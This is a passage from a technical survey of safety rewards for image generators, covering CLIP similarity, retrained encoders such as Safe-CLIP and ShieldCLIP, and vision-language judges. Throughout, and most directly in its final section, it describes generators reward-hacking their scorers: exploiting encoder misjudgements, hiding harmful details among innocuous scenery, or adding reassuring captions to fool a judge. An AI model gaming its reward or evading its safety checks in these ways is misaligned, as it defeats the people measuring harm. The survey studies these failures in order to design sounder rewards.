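In an invented example, 60 percent of a generator's images for a prompt are harmless, with a reward of 0.27. Another 39 percent are harmful, with a reward of 0.25. The last 1 percent are harmful in an unusual style that the encoder misjudges, and they have a reward of 0.30.

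| Penalty weight β | Average reward | Harmful images with low scores | All harmful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.263 | 39% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 0.268 | 18% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 0.276 | 6% | 30% |
| 0.005 | 0.296 | 0.2% | 87% |

The reward rises with every row, but harm falls at first and then more than doubles. A detector that misses the same harms as the reward would show near-complete success in the last row. The best β minimizes the last column, and finding it requires a measure of harm that doesn't share the reward's errors. Group normalization makes the choice of β less transparent, because dividing small score differences by a small standard deviation enlarges them, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

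In practice, the KL penalty limits the damage. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AR-GRPO*, trained a generator with a reward that summed CLIP similarity, HPSv2, an image-quality score and a vision-language model's judgement of realism. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real photographs the generator covers, fell from 0.46 to 0.32 without the penalty and to 0.40 with it. Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better, rose from 5.46 to 7.83 without the penalty and to 5.91 with it.

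The penalty didn't fully prevent reward hacking. Late in training, the reward kept rising while performance got worse, so Yuan and colleagues evaluated versions from steps 100 and 300. Stopping early and putting a smaller weight on the reward also protect against reward hacking. When Zhou and colleagues used a very large weight on ImageReward, the score gained little over moderate settings, while HPSv2, CLIPScore and an aesthetic score all worsened with further optimization. Those results were averaged over only three pictures. Choosing when to stop, like choosing β, requires a measure other than the reward.

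Safety training also involves a conflict that quality training mostly avoids, because it has to correct the original model's behaviour while penalising drift from that model. If a generator draws nudity in 99 percent of its images for some prompt, a version that does so in 1 percent has a KL divergence of at least 4.5 from the original. Keeping the best-scoring of about 240 images produces the same divergence. A penalty strong enough to prevent that much drift would also prevent this reduction in nudity, so a designer has to allow large changes, including bad ones.

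### Coarser rewards

A system has less incentive to pursue tiny increases in the cosine if they don't change its reward. Huang and colleagues replaced the continuous score with a one-time reward of 1 when the similarity passed a threshold. They set the threshold using the scores of correctly matched trajectories and instructions. A second version, BiMI, also subtracted the frequency with which the agent had recently triggered the reward, so that rewards triggered too easily counted for less.

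With Pixl2R, coarse rewards repaired some of the damage. The threshold alone raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 31.2 but changed little in the other two games. BiMI reached 37.5 in Minigrid but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0. Adding the novelty reward to BiMI gave the best Montezuma score for Pixl2R, 0.267, compared with 0.174 from novelty alone. In Crafter the combination reached only 11.0, while an agent trained without the cosine, on just the game's own reward, scored 16.8.

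For an image generator, a designer could round the cosines. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, the four scores in the earlier example (0.262, 0.258, 0.271 and 0.265) all become 0.25. Their advantages are then zero, so the generator doesn't learn from noise. But scores of 0.274 and 0.276 round to 0.25 and 0.30, and normalization turns that difference into a full-sized update. Rounding therefore makes updates from noise rarer but doesn't eliminate them. It also can't help when the error is large, as with the missing sunglasses. Applying rounding to image generators is an extrapolation, because Huang and colleagues tested agents in games.

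### Pairwise comparison

Wang and colleagues tested whether the win rates in *Pref-GRPO*, each image's share of wins within its group, help by themselves. They converted scores from UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores images one at a time, into win rates. Training on the raw scores had made the images unnaturally dark. Training on the win rates greatly reduced this darkening and raised the GenEval score from 67.3 to 68.1. Using a model that compares two images directly raised it to 70.5.

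Win rates still turn trivial differences into full-sized updates, so the improvement more plausibly comes from limiting outliers. In a group of eight, an image with an extreme score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, but the top image in a ranking gets only 1.53. This caps the influence of a single misjudged image, which is useful against the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe.

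However, the conversion keeps the order of the scores, so if a cosine ranks the face without sunglasses first, its win rate does too. The larger improvement came from the direct comparison model, which was not an embedding similarity. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random tenth of that model's decisions, the GenEval score fell only from 70.5 to 70.1. Random reversals partly cancel out over many comparisons, but the errors that cause reward hacking don't, because they are all in the same direction.

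Pairwise comparison may also make cosine similarity safer to use as a minor part of a reward. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP similarity to the win rates, GenEval rose to 71.3 and the quality scores fell slightly, with no obvious reward hacking. The comparisons slow training, however. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight images, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16.

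### Ensembles of rewards

Averaging several rewards helps more when their errors are less correlated. Suppose four scores each have a correlation of 0.6 with the true value. If their errors are independent, the average has a correlation of 0.83, and using it to pick the top image out of 1,000 gains 2.70 standard deviations in true value, compared with 1.94 for a single score. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, the gain is only 2.10, and adding more such scores could not raise it above 2.16.

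Scores built on CLIP probably resemble the second case, since they start from the same encoder or similar web data. When Wang and colleagues trained on the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP similarity, the GenEval score was 64.9, compared with 59.3 after training on HPSv2 alone and 62.9 for the original generator. Adding CLIP similarity reduced the garish colours but didn't eliminate them.

Combining different kinds of score works better, but some faults remain. Hong and colleagues found that HPS and the object detector together raised the larger Janus-Pro model's WISE score from 0.469 to 0.516, although HPS alone had lowered it. The pictures still had strong colours, and they still had structural faults because neither score reliably penalized them. Hong and colleagues then rewarded pictures without these faults, using a vision-language model whose instructions were tuned on about 200 images. Adding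 this reward to HPS raised the larger model's realism score from 0.475 to 0.661. They could build the reward only because they had already found the faults in the trained generator's pictures.

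## Whether retrained encoders or question-answering models measure harm better

CLIP was not trained to measure harm, and its cosine similarity captures poorly how the parts of a picture relate. Some researchers have tried to fix the encoder by retraining it on matched safe and unsafe content. Others replace the cosine with a vision-language model's answer to a question about the picture. Either method could replace plain CLIP similarity in a reward, so both have to pass the same validity tests.

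### Moving unsafe content towards safe content

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) wanted an embedding space that is "invariant with respect to inappropriate inputs", so that an unsafe picture gets the embedding the original CLIP would give to a cleaned-up version of it. For training, they built ViSU, a dataset of 165,000 sets of four items: a harmless photograph v, its caption t, a language model's unsafe rewriting t* of that caption, and an image v* generated from t*.

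Write V and T for the image and text encoders during retraining, and $V_0$ and $T_0$ for frozen copies of the originals. One loss pulls each unsafe item towards the original embedding of its safe counterpart:

$$L=-\cos\big(V(v^*),V_0(v)\big)-\cos\big(T(t^*),T_0(t)\big)$$

A contrastive loss, like CLIP's own, trains the encoders to match each unsafe caption to its safe image within a batch, and each unsafe image to its safe caption. Two preservation losses take the same forms but use only safe items, to keep the embeddings of harmless content where they were.

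Retraining also shifted the embeddings of harmless content. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) reports that average accuracy at sorting ordinary pictures into named categories fell from 74.3 percent with CLIP to 52.2 percent with Safe-CLIP. It attributes the drop to training on fixed pairs of unsafe and safe content. In the ViSU dataset, for example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a safe caption about a cake. The contrastive loss then pushes the gun caption away from every other safe photograph in the batch, including any of a child at a table.

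SafeR-CLIP instead picks the safe caption $\hat t$ whose CLIP embedding is closest to the unsafe caption, and minimizes

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big[\cos(V(v^*),T_0(t^*))-\cos(V(v^*),T_0(\hat t))\big]\Big)$$

The image encoder's loss falls as an unsafe image's embedding moves away from the unsafe caption and towards the safe one. The loss doesn't use any other captions in the batch. A matching loss trains the text encoder. Average accuracy recovered to 60.2 percent, which is still 14 points below CLIP's.

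Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, found a different fault in the data. Safe-CLIP treats every generated caption and image as unsafe, but the image generated from an unsafe caption about fraud may show an ordinary office. They built a larger dataset, ViSUv2, and labelled each generated caption and image separately. Only about half of the pairs had both an unsafe caption and an unsafe image.

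| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Keeps both near their original embeddings |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Keeps the caption, moves the image |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Keeps the image, moves the caption |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Moves both and keeps them matched to each other |

Training moves the embedding of an unsafe item towards that of its real safe counterpart. If only one item in a generated pair is unsafe, its embedding also moves towards that of the safe item. When Poppi and colleagues ignored the safety labels and trained ShieldCLIP as if every generated item were unsafe, the share of unsafe captions that retrieved a harmful image rose from 3.5 to 14.1 percent.

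The image labels came from NudeNet and Q16, and an image counted as unsafe if either detector flagged it. People agreed with 81 percent of these labels in a check of 1,000 pairs. ShieldCLIP learned what counts as harmful from these labels, including the detectors' mistakes. In the paper's example of a harmless caption with an unsafe image, the caption describes an operating room and the image shows disturbing surgery. Training moves such an image away from its original embedding, which is wrong if the score is supposed to separate surgery from assault (premise 4).

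### Zero percent one way, 100 percent the other

Researchers test these encoders by using an unsafe caption or image to search a pool of safe and unsafe items. The harmful rate is the share of queries whose top result is harmful. For ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues also tried replacing all the contrastive losses with plain cosine alignment. The table includes the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4 with each text encoder, and the images' CLIP similarity to harmless prompts.

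| Encoder | Unsafe caption finds harmful image | Unsafe image finds harmful caption | Fréchet Inception Distance | Prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2% | 95.4% | 14.7 | 0.266 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 20.8% | 17.8 | 0.255 |
| Cosine alignment only | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.3 | 0.096 |

Poppi and colleagues describe the cosine-only encoder as degenerate and say that aligning points one by one doesn't preserve the relations between images and texts. The encoder would have appeared perfectly safe in a test that searched only with captions.

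It may have failed because nearly all queries of one kind ended up with the same embedding, which would explain the round numbers. Cosine losses only pull embeddings together, whereas contrastive losses also push mismatched ones apart. When queries share an embedding, they all retrieve the same item, so the harmful rate is 0 or 100 percent, depending on whether that item is harmful. The ruined images fit this conjecture, since a generator whose prompts all have similar embeddings can't draw what each prompt describes.

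### Whether a redirected encoder can still detect harm

Suppose retraining succeeds completely, so that $V(v^*)=V_0(v)$ for every unsafe image and $V(v)=V_0(v)$ for every safe one. Then for any anchor text with embedding a,

$$\cos\big(V(v^*),a\big)-\cos\big(V(v),a\big)=0$$

An encoder that fully meets Safe-CLIP's goal gives the harmful picture and its harmless counterpart the same score, regardless of the anchor. Premise 2 requires the score to change with harm, so such an encoder is useless for detecting harm. Group Relative Policy Optimization would make this worse by enlarging any small differences in score that remained.

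Redirecting the text encoder also causes problems. With ShieldCLIP, the best match for an unsafe caption was a safe image in 96.5 percent of searches. This makes ShieldCLIP a good search engine but would make it a bad source of unsafe anchors, because a reward that subtracts similarity to such an anchor might penalize harmless images most.

In practice, retraining leaves some information about harm in the encoder. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) reports how often an unsafe caption still retrieved its own unsafe image from a mixed pool: 68.4 percent of the time with CLIP and 47.7 percent with Safe-CLIP. When images were used to retrieve captions, the rates were 67.1 percent with CLIP and 32.1 percent with Safe-CLIP. A detector could use the remaining information, but it would be relying on the retraining's failure to remove it.

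Two combinations of the original and retrained encoders look more promising, though none of these papers tests either as a reward. The first compares the original embedding of the image with the redirected embedding of the prompt, $\cos(V_0(x),T(p))$. The image embedding keeps its information about harm, while an unsafe prompt acts roughly like its safe version. *SafeDiffusion-R1* does something similar with one fixed safety direction, but leaves the unsafe prompt in the reward at full weight. The second measures how far retraining moved an image, $1-\cos(V(x),V_0(x))$. That distance should be small for safe images and large for unsafe ones, but the fall in ordinary accuracy suggests that retraining also moved many safe images.

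The hyperbolic method avoids the problem by separating safe from unsafe content. It places safe items near the origin of a curved space and unsafe ones further out, so distance from the origin can serve as a harm score. It was 99.5 percent accurate on 1,000 images from NudeNet's data. But each detector's accuracy and miss rate add up to 100 percent, so all 1,000 images evidently showed nudity, and flagging every one would have scored higher. On a mixed set of 442 images, the method was 78.9 percent accurate, compared with 77.8 percent for a method based on CLIP distances. Even that small lead is doubtful, because the reported error rates, 16.5 percent of safe images and 6.8 percent of unsafe ones, imply an accuracy of at least 83.5 percent, which conflicts with the reported 78.9 percent.

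Retraining can also target robustness rather than harm. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* describes an attack on a widely used detector of unsafe images that runs on CLIP embeddings. An attacker with full access to the detector could alter unsafe images so that it caught none of them. Under a weaker attack that used only the CLIP model, a version of CLIP retrained for robustness still detected unsafe images well, though it rejected more safe ones. This is relevant to premise 7, but the attacks altered existing images, while training a generator can change an image's whole composition.

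The best evidence for ShieldCLIP comes from its use inside a generator. As the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, it cut the share of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged on the I2P prompts from 38.1 to 3.5 percent. The share flagged by LlavaGuard, which wasn't used to label the training data, fell from 24.8 to 1.8 percent. In 1,200 comparisons, 20 people preferred ShieldCLIP's images for safety close to 90 percent of the time against each of three rivals, with ties split equally. These are strong results for a safety method, but they don't show that cosine similarity computed with ShieldCLIP measures harm, because the tests used the encoder to generate images and not to score them.

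Retrieval rates also vary between papers. Yousaf and colleagues report that, with unsafe images from NudeNet's data as queries, SafeR-CLIP returned a harmful caption 10.7 percent of the time, against 94.1 percent for CLIP. The ShieldCLIP paper reports 70.3 percent for SafeR-CLIP and 65.6 percent for CLIP on nominally the same test, which would make SafeR-CLIP worse than the model without retraining. The captions in the search pool may explain some of the difference. Until the cause is known, a harmful rate from one paper is weak evidence of how an encoder would perform in another laboratory.

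### Turning an answer into a score

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, worked out how to turn a question-answering model's reply into VQAScore. They put a text into the template "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The model gives every word or word fragment w in its vocabulary a number $\ell_w$ for how well it would fit as the start of the answer. VQAScore is the probability of "Yes":

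$$P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{image},\text{question})=\frac{\exp(\ell_{\text{Yes}})}{\sum_w\exp(\ell_w)}$$

For a safety reward, the text could describe a harm and the reward could be one minus this probability. The answer comes from a network that processes the image and the words together, rather than from a cosine between two separately computed vectors, so it can depend on who is holding the knife.

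Question-answering models do much better than embedding similarity where word order matters. On Winoground, a benchmark of captions with rearranged words, plain CLIP similarity chose the right image for both captions in 11.5 percent of cases and HPSv2 in 7.8 percent. VQAScore reached 41.3 percent with LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and 57.5 percent with CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained. People scored 88.5 percent. On a handful of cases with negation, CLIP scored zero by the strictest measure and CLIP-FlanT5 scored 60 percent, so encoders tuned to negated captions may be less necessary.

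Both LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-FlanT5 get their image features from a CLIP encoder. Much of the information missing from the cosine was therefore already in CLIP's features, as Koishigarina and colleagues also found. But anything that CLIP's image encoder discards is lost to these models too. Agreement between a CLIP cosine and a VQAScore can therefore still be partly method variance, because both depend on the same kind of encoder.

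The probability of a "Yes" answer can also be biased. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80 percent of one set of questions whose correct answer was "No". Lin and colleagues argue that using the probability instead of the answer itself reduces the effect of this bias. A bias that adds the same amount to every image's log-odds can change which images pass a fixed threshold but not how they rank, as with the modality gap. A bias that differs between images can change the ranking, as happened when VQAScore treated racial groups differently for flattering and unflattering texts.

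Lin and colleagues validated VQAScore as a measure of whether a picture matches its prompt. They say it doesn't evaluate toxicity and would probably need fine-tuning to do so. *DEPICT* (2026) still uses VQAScore's question to measure prompt matching, as one component of a newer score.

### Recognizing a swastika and calling it unsafe

A model can correctly identify what a picture shows and still misclassify whether it is safe. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested these two abilities separately in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*. Their dataset, UnsafeConcepts, covers 75 concepts such as swastikas, assaults and sexual harassment.

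They collected the pictures with CLIP, so the study is a rare direct test of harm-related texts as anchors. For each concept, they took the 50 unsafe images from *UnsafeBench* with the highest cosine similarity to the concept's name, 3,750 in all. Three experts found that only 1,567 (42 percent) clearly showed the concept. That figure somewhat understates CLIP's accuracy, because the collection has only about 4,000 unsafe images, too few to include 50 good examples of every concept. Even so, the images closest to a phrase like "cyberbullying" often don't show it.

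Qu and colleagues then gave the 1,567 confirmed images to eight vision-language models. They tested recognition by asking which of four unsafe concepts an image showed, and judgement by asking five general questions, such as whether the image was safe for viewing on social media. They also asked the judgement questions with a blank image, naming the concept in the text instead.

Five of the eight models identified the concept shown in an image in 90 to 97 percent of their valid answers, but the eight models labeled only between 14 and 70 percent of the same images unsafe. LLaVA-7B correctly identified what an image showed 93 percent of the time but labeled only 37 percent of the images unsafe. When the concept was named in words, the models labeled 81 to 95 percent of cases unsafe. They seem to have learned that cyberbullying is harmful but fail to apply this to a picture of it. In one case,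 LLaVA-7B described the person and the laptop but not the insult written in the image.

The recognition scores somewhat overstate how well the models recognise unsafe concepts. All four answer options were unsafe concepts from different categories, so a rough idea of the image was often enough to pick the right one. The test included no safe images, so it could not measure false alarms. A third of all answers contained no choice, mostly because the model refused, and the scores exclude these. The judgement test counted refusals as correct.

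The wording of the question strongly affected the models' answers. In a further test, the question described a particular use of the image. For a Confederate flag, the harmful use was a post promoting activities and the acceptable one was a historical documentary. LLaVA-7B correctly judged 95 percent of the images unacceptable for the harmful uses, but it also judged about 74 percent unacceptable for the harmless uses. That was twice the 37 percent it had called unsafe when the question mentioned no particular use. InstructBLIP-7B and InternLM showed the same pattern less strongly. The description of the documentary mentions extremist movements, and such words may make a model more likely to judge an image unacceptable even when the described purpose is harmless.

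This limits one possible advantage of question-answering models, which is that a question can supply context, such as consent or purpose, that an image-only score can't reflect. These three models used that context poorly when it was innocent. They may do better with narrower questions, because recognition was their stronger ability. A designer could ask whether a picture shows a bleeding wound and use a written policy to decide how to treat wounds. In *FVH-Bench*, GPT-5.4 did very well with separate questions about content, harm and innocent context, but it is far more capable than the models tested here.

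Training can also improve the verdicts. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 51 to 88 percent on unsafe test images and fell from 96 to 92 percent on safe ones. The safe images were everyday objects from ImageNet, so the test doesn't measure how well the model judges surgery or museum displays. On the Socio-Moral Image Database, where the contrast between safe and unsafe images is less obvious, accuracy rose only from 67 to 72 percent.

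### Benchmarks for reward models

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of scorer as sources of training feedback. Each test item has an instruction, a better image and a worse one, and the scorer has to choose the better one. In one of the two safety parts, GPT-3.5 removed the one or two most toxic words from an inappropriate prompt, and an image generator made one image from the original prompt and one from the edited prompt. In the other, an image editor covered the offensive area of an existing picture with a suitable object.

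CLIP scored the safe image higher in only 12.7 percent of the safety pairs, or 33.3 percent excluding ties. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that vision-language models give more accurate feedback on safety than CLIP-style scorers, but that CLIP-style scorers beat open vision-language models on image quality and on matching the prompt.

The benchmark scored CLIP on the image's similarity to the instruction, but gave the vision-language models a written safety rubric. If the instruction is the toxic prompt, a good matching score should be higher for the toxic image. CLIP's poor result therefore doesn't show how it would have done with anchors that describe the harm, which a fair comparison would have included. As with Helbling and colleagues' edited pairs, a scorer could also pass by detecting signs of editing.

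MJ-Bench also tests premise 6, that scorers treat demographic groups equally. It compares images of people of different ages, races and genders in the same occupation, and counts a pair as correct if the two scores differ by less than a threshold. A scorer that gives everyone the same score gets a perfect result, so coarse ratings have an advantage. The test would be more convincing if it also checked that the scorer can tell harmful images from harmless ones within each group.

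In the more recent ShieldCLIP experiments, LlavaGuard and the combination of NudeNet and Q16 graded the same images. These are the shares they flagged among images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Prompts | NudeNet or Q16 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, hate | 40.5% | 16.1% |
| I2P, violence | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| I2P, sexual | 24.1% | 44.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 40.0% | 70.7% |

SneakyPrompt is a set of prompts written to get explicit images past filters. Q16 and LlavaGuard give different results for which I2P category is worst, so the choice of method would affect which problems a generator is trained to fix. LlavaGuard's higher figures for sexual prompts are plausible, because Q16's developers didn't build it around sexual content, but there are no human labels for these images to check either method against. After safety training, the two methods' results agreed much more closely,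 and ShieldCLIP ranked first on average under both.

### What a generator could exploit

Question-answering models take far more compute to run. CLIP-FlanT5's language model has 11 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the CLIP model that Safe-CLIP retrains. A cosine reward embeds each anchor and each image once. A question-answering reward needs a new pass for every pair of question and image, so ten questions about 16 images take 160 passes per prompt. Noise optimization also can't get the gradients it needs when a company's model returns only text.

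A question-answering model's refusals are hard to score in a reward. If a refusal counts as unsafe, training will steer the generator away from any subject that makes the model refuse, even when the picture is harmless. If it counts as safe, the most shocking pictures may get the highest reward. Dropping refused images would remove the hardest cases from training.

Numerical ratings are another weak point. Chen and colleagues found that vision-language models were generally more accurate and consistent when they chose from verbal grades than when they gave numbers. But verbal grades produce many ties, as Hong and colleagues' vision-language reward did, and the generator learns nothing from a tie. Using a probability as the reward instead breaks the ties, but group normalization can then magnify trivial differences, as it does with cosine similarities.

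Hong and colleagues' vision-language reward did not prevent reward hacking, and the LLaVA penalty in *SafeDiffusion-R1* lowered the unsafe score only modestly. In the UnsafeConcepts results, LLaVA-7B often overlooked a small offensive detail in an ordinary scene, so a generator rewarded for safe verdicts might learn to surround a harmful element with furniture and smiling people instead of removing it. A model that reads text might also rate a picture as safer if it contains a reassuring caption. None of these studies both trained a generator on such verdicts and had people check the pictures for either trick.
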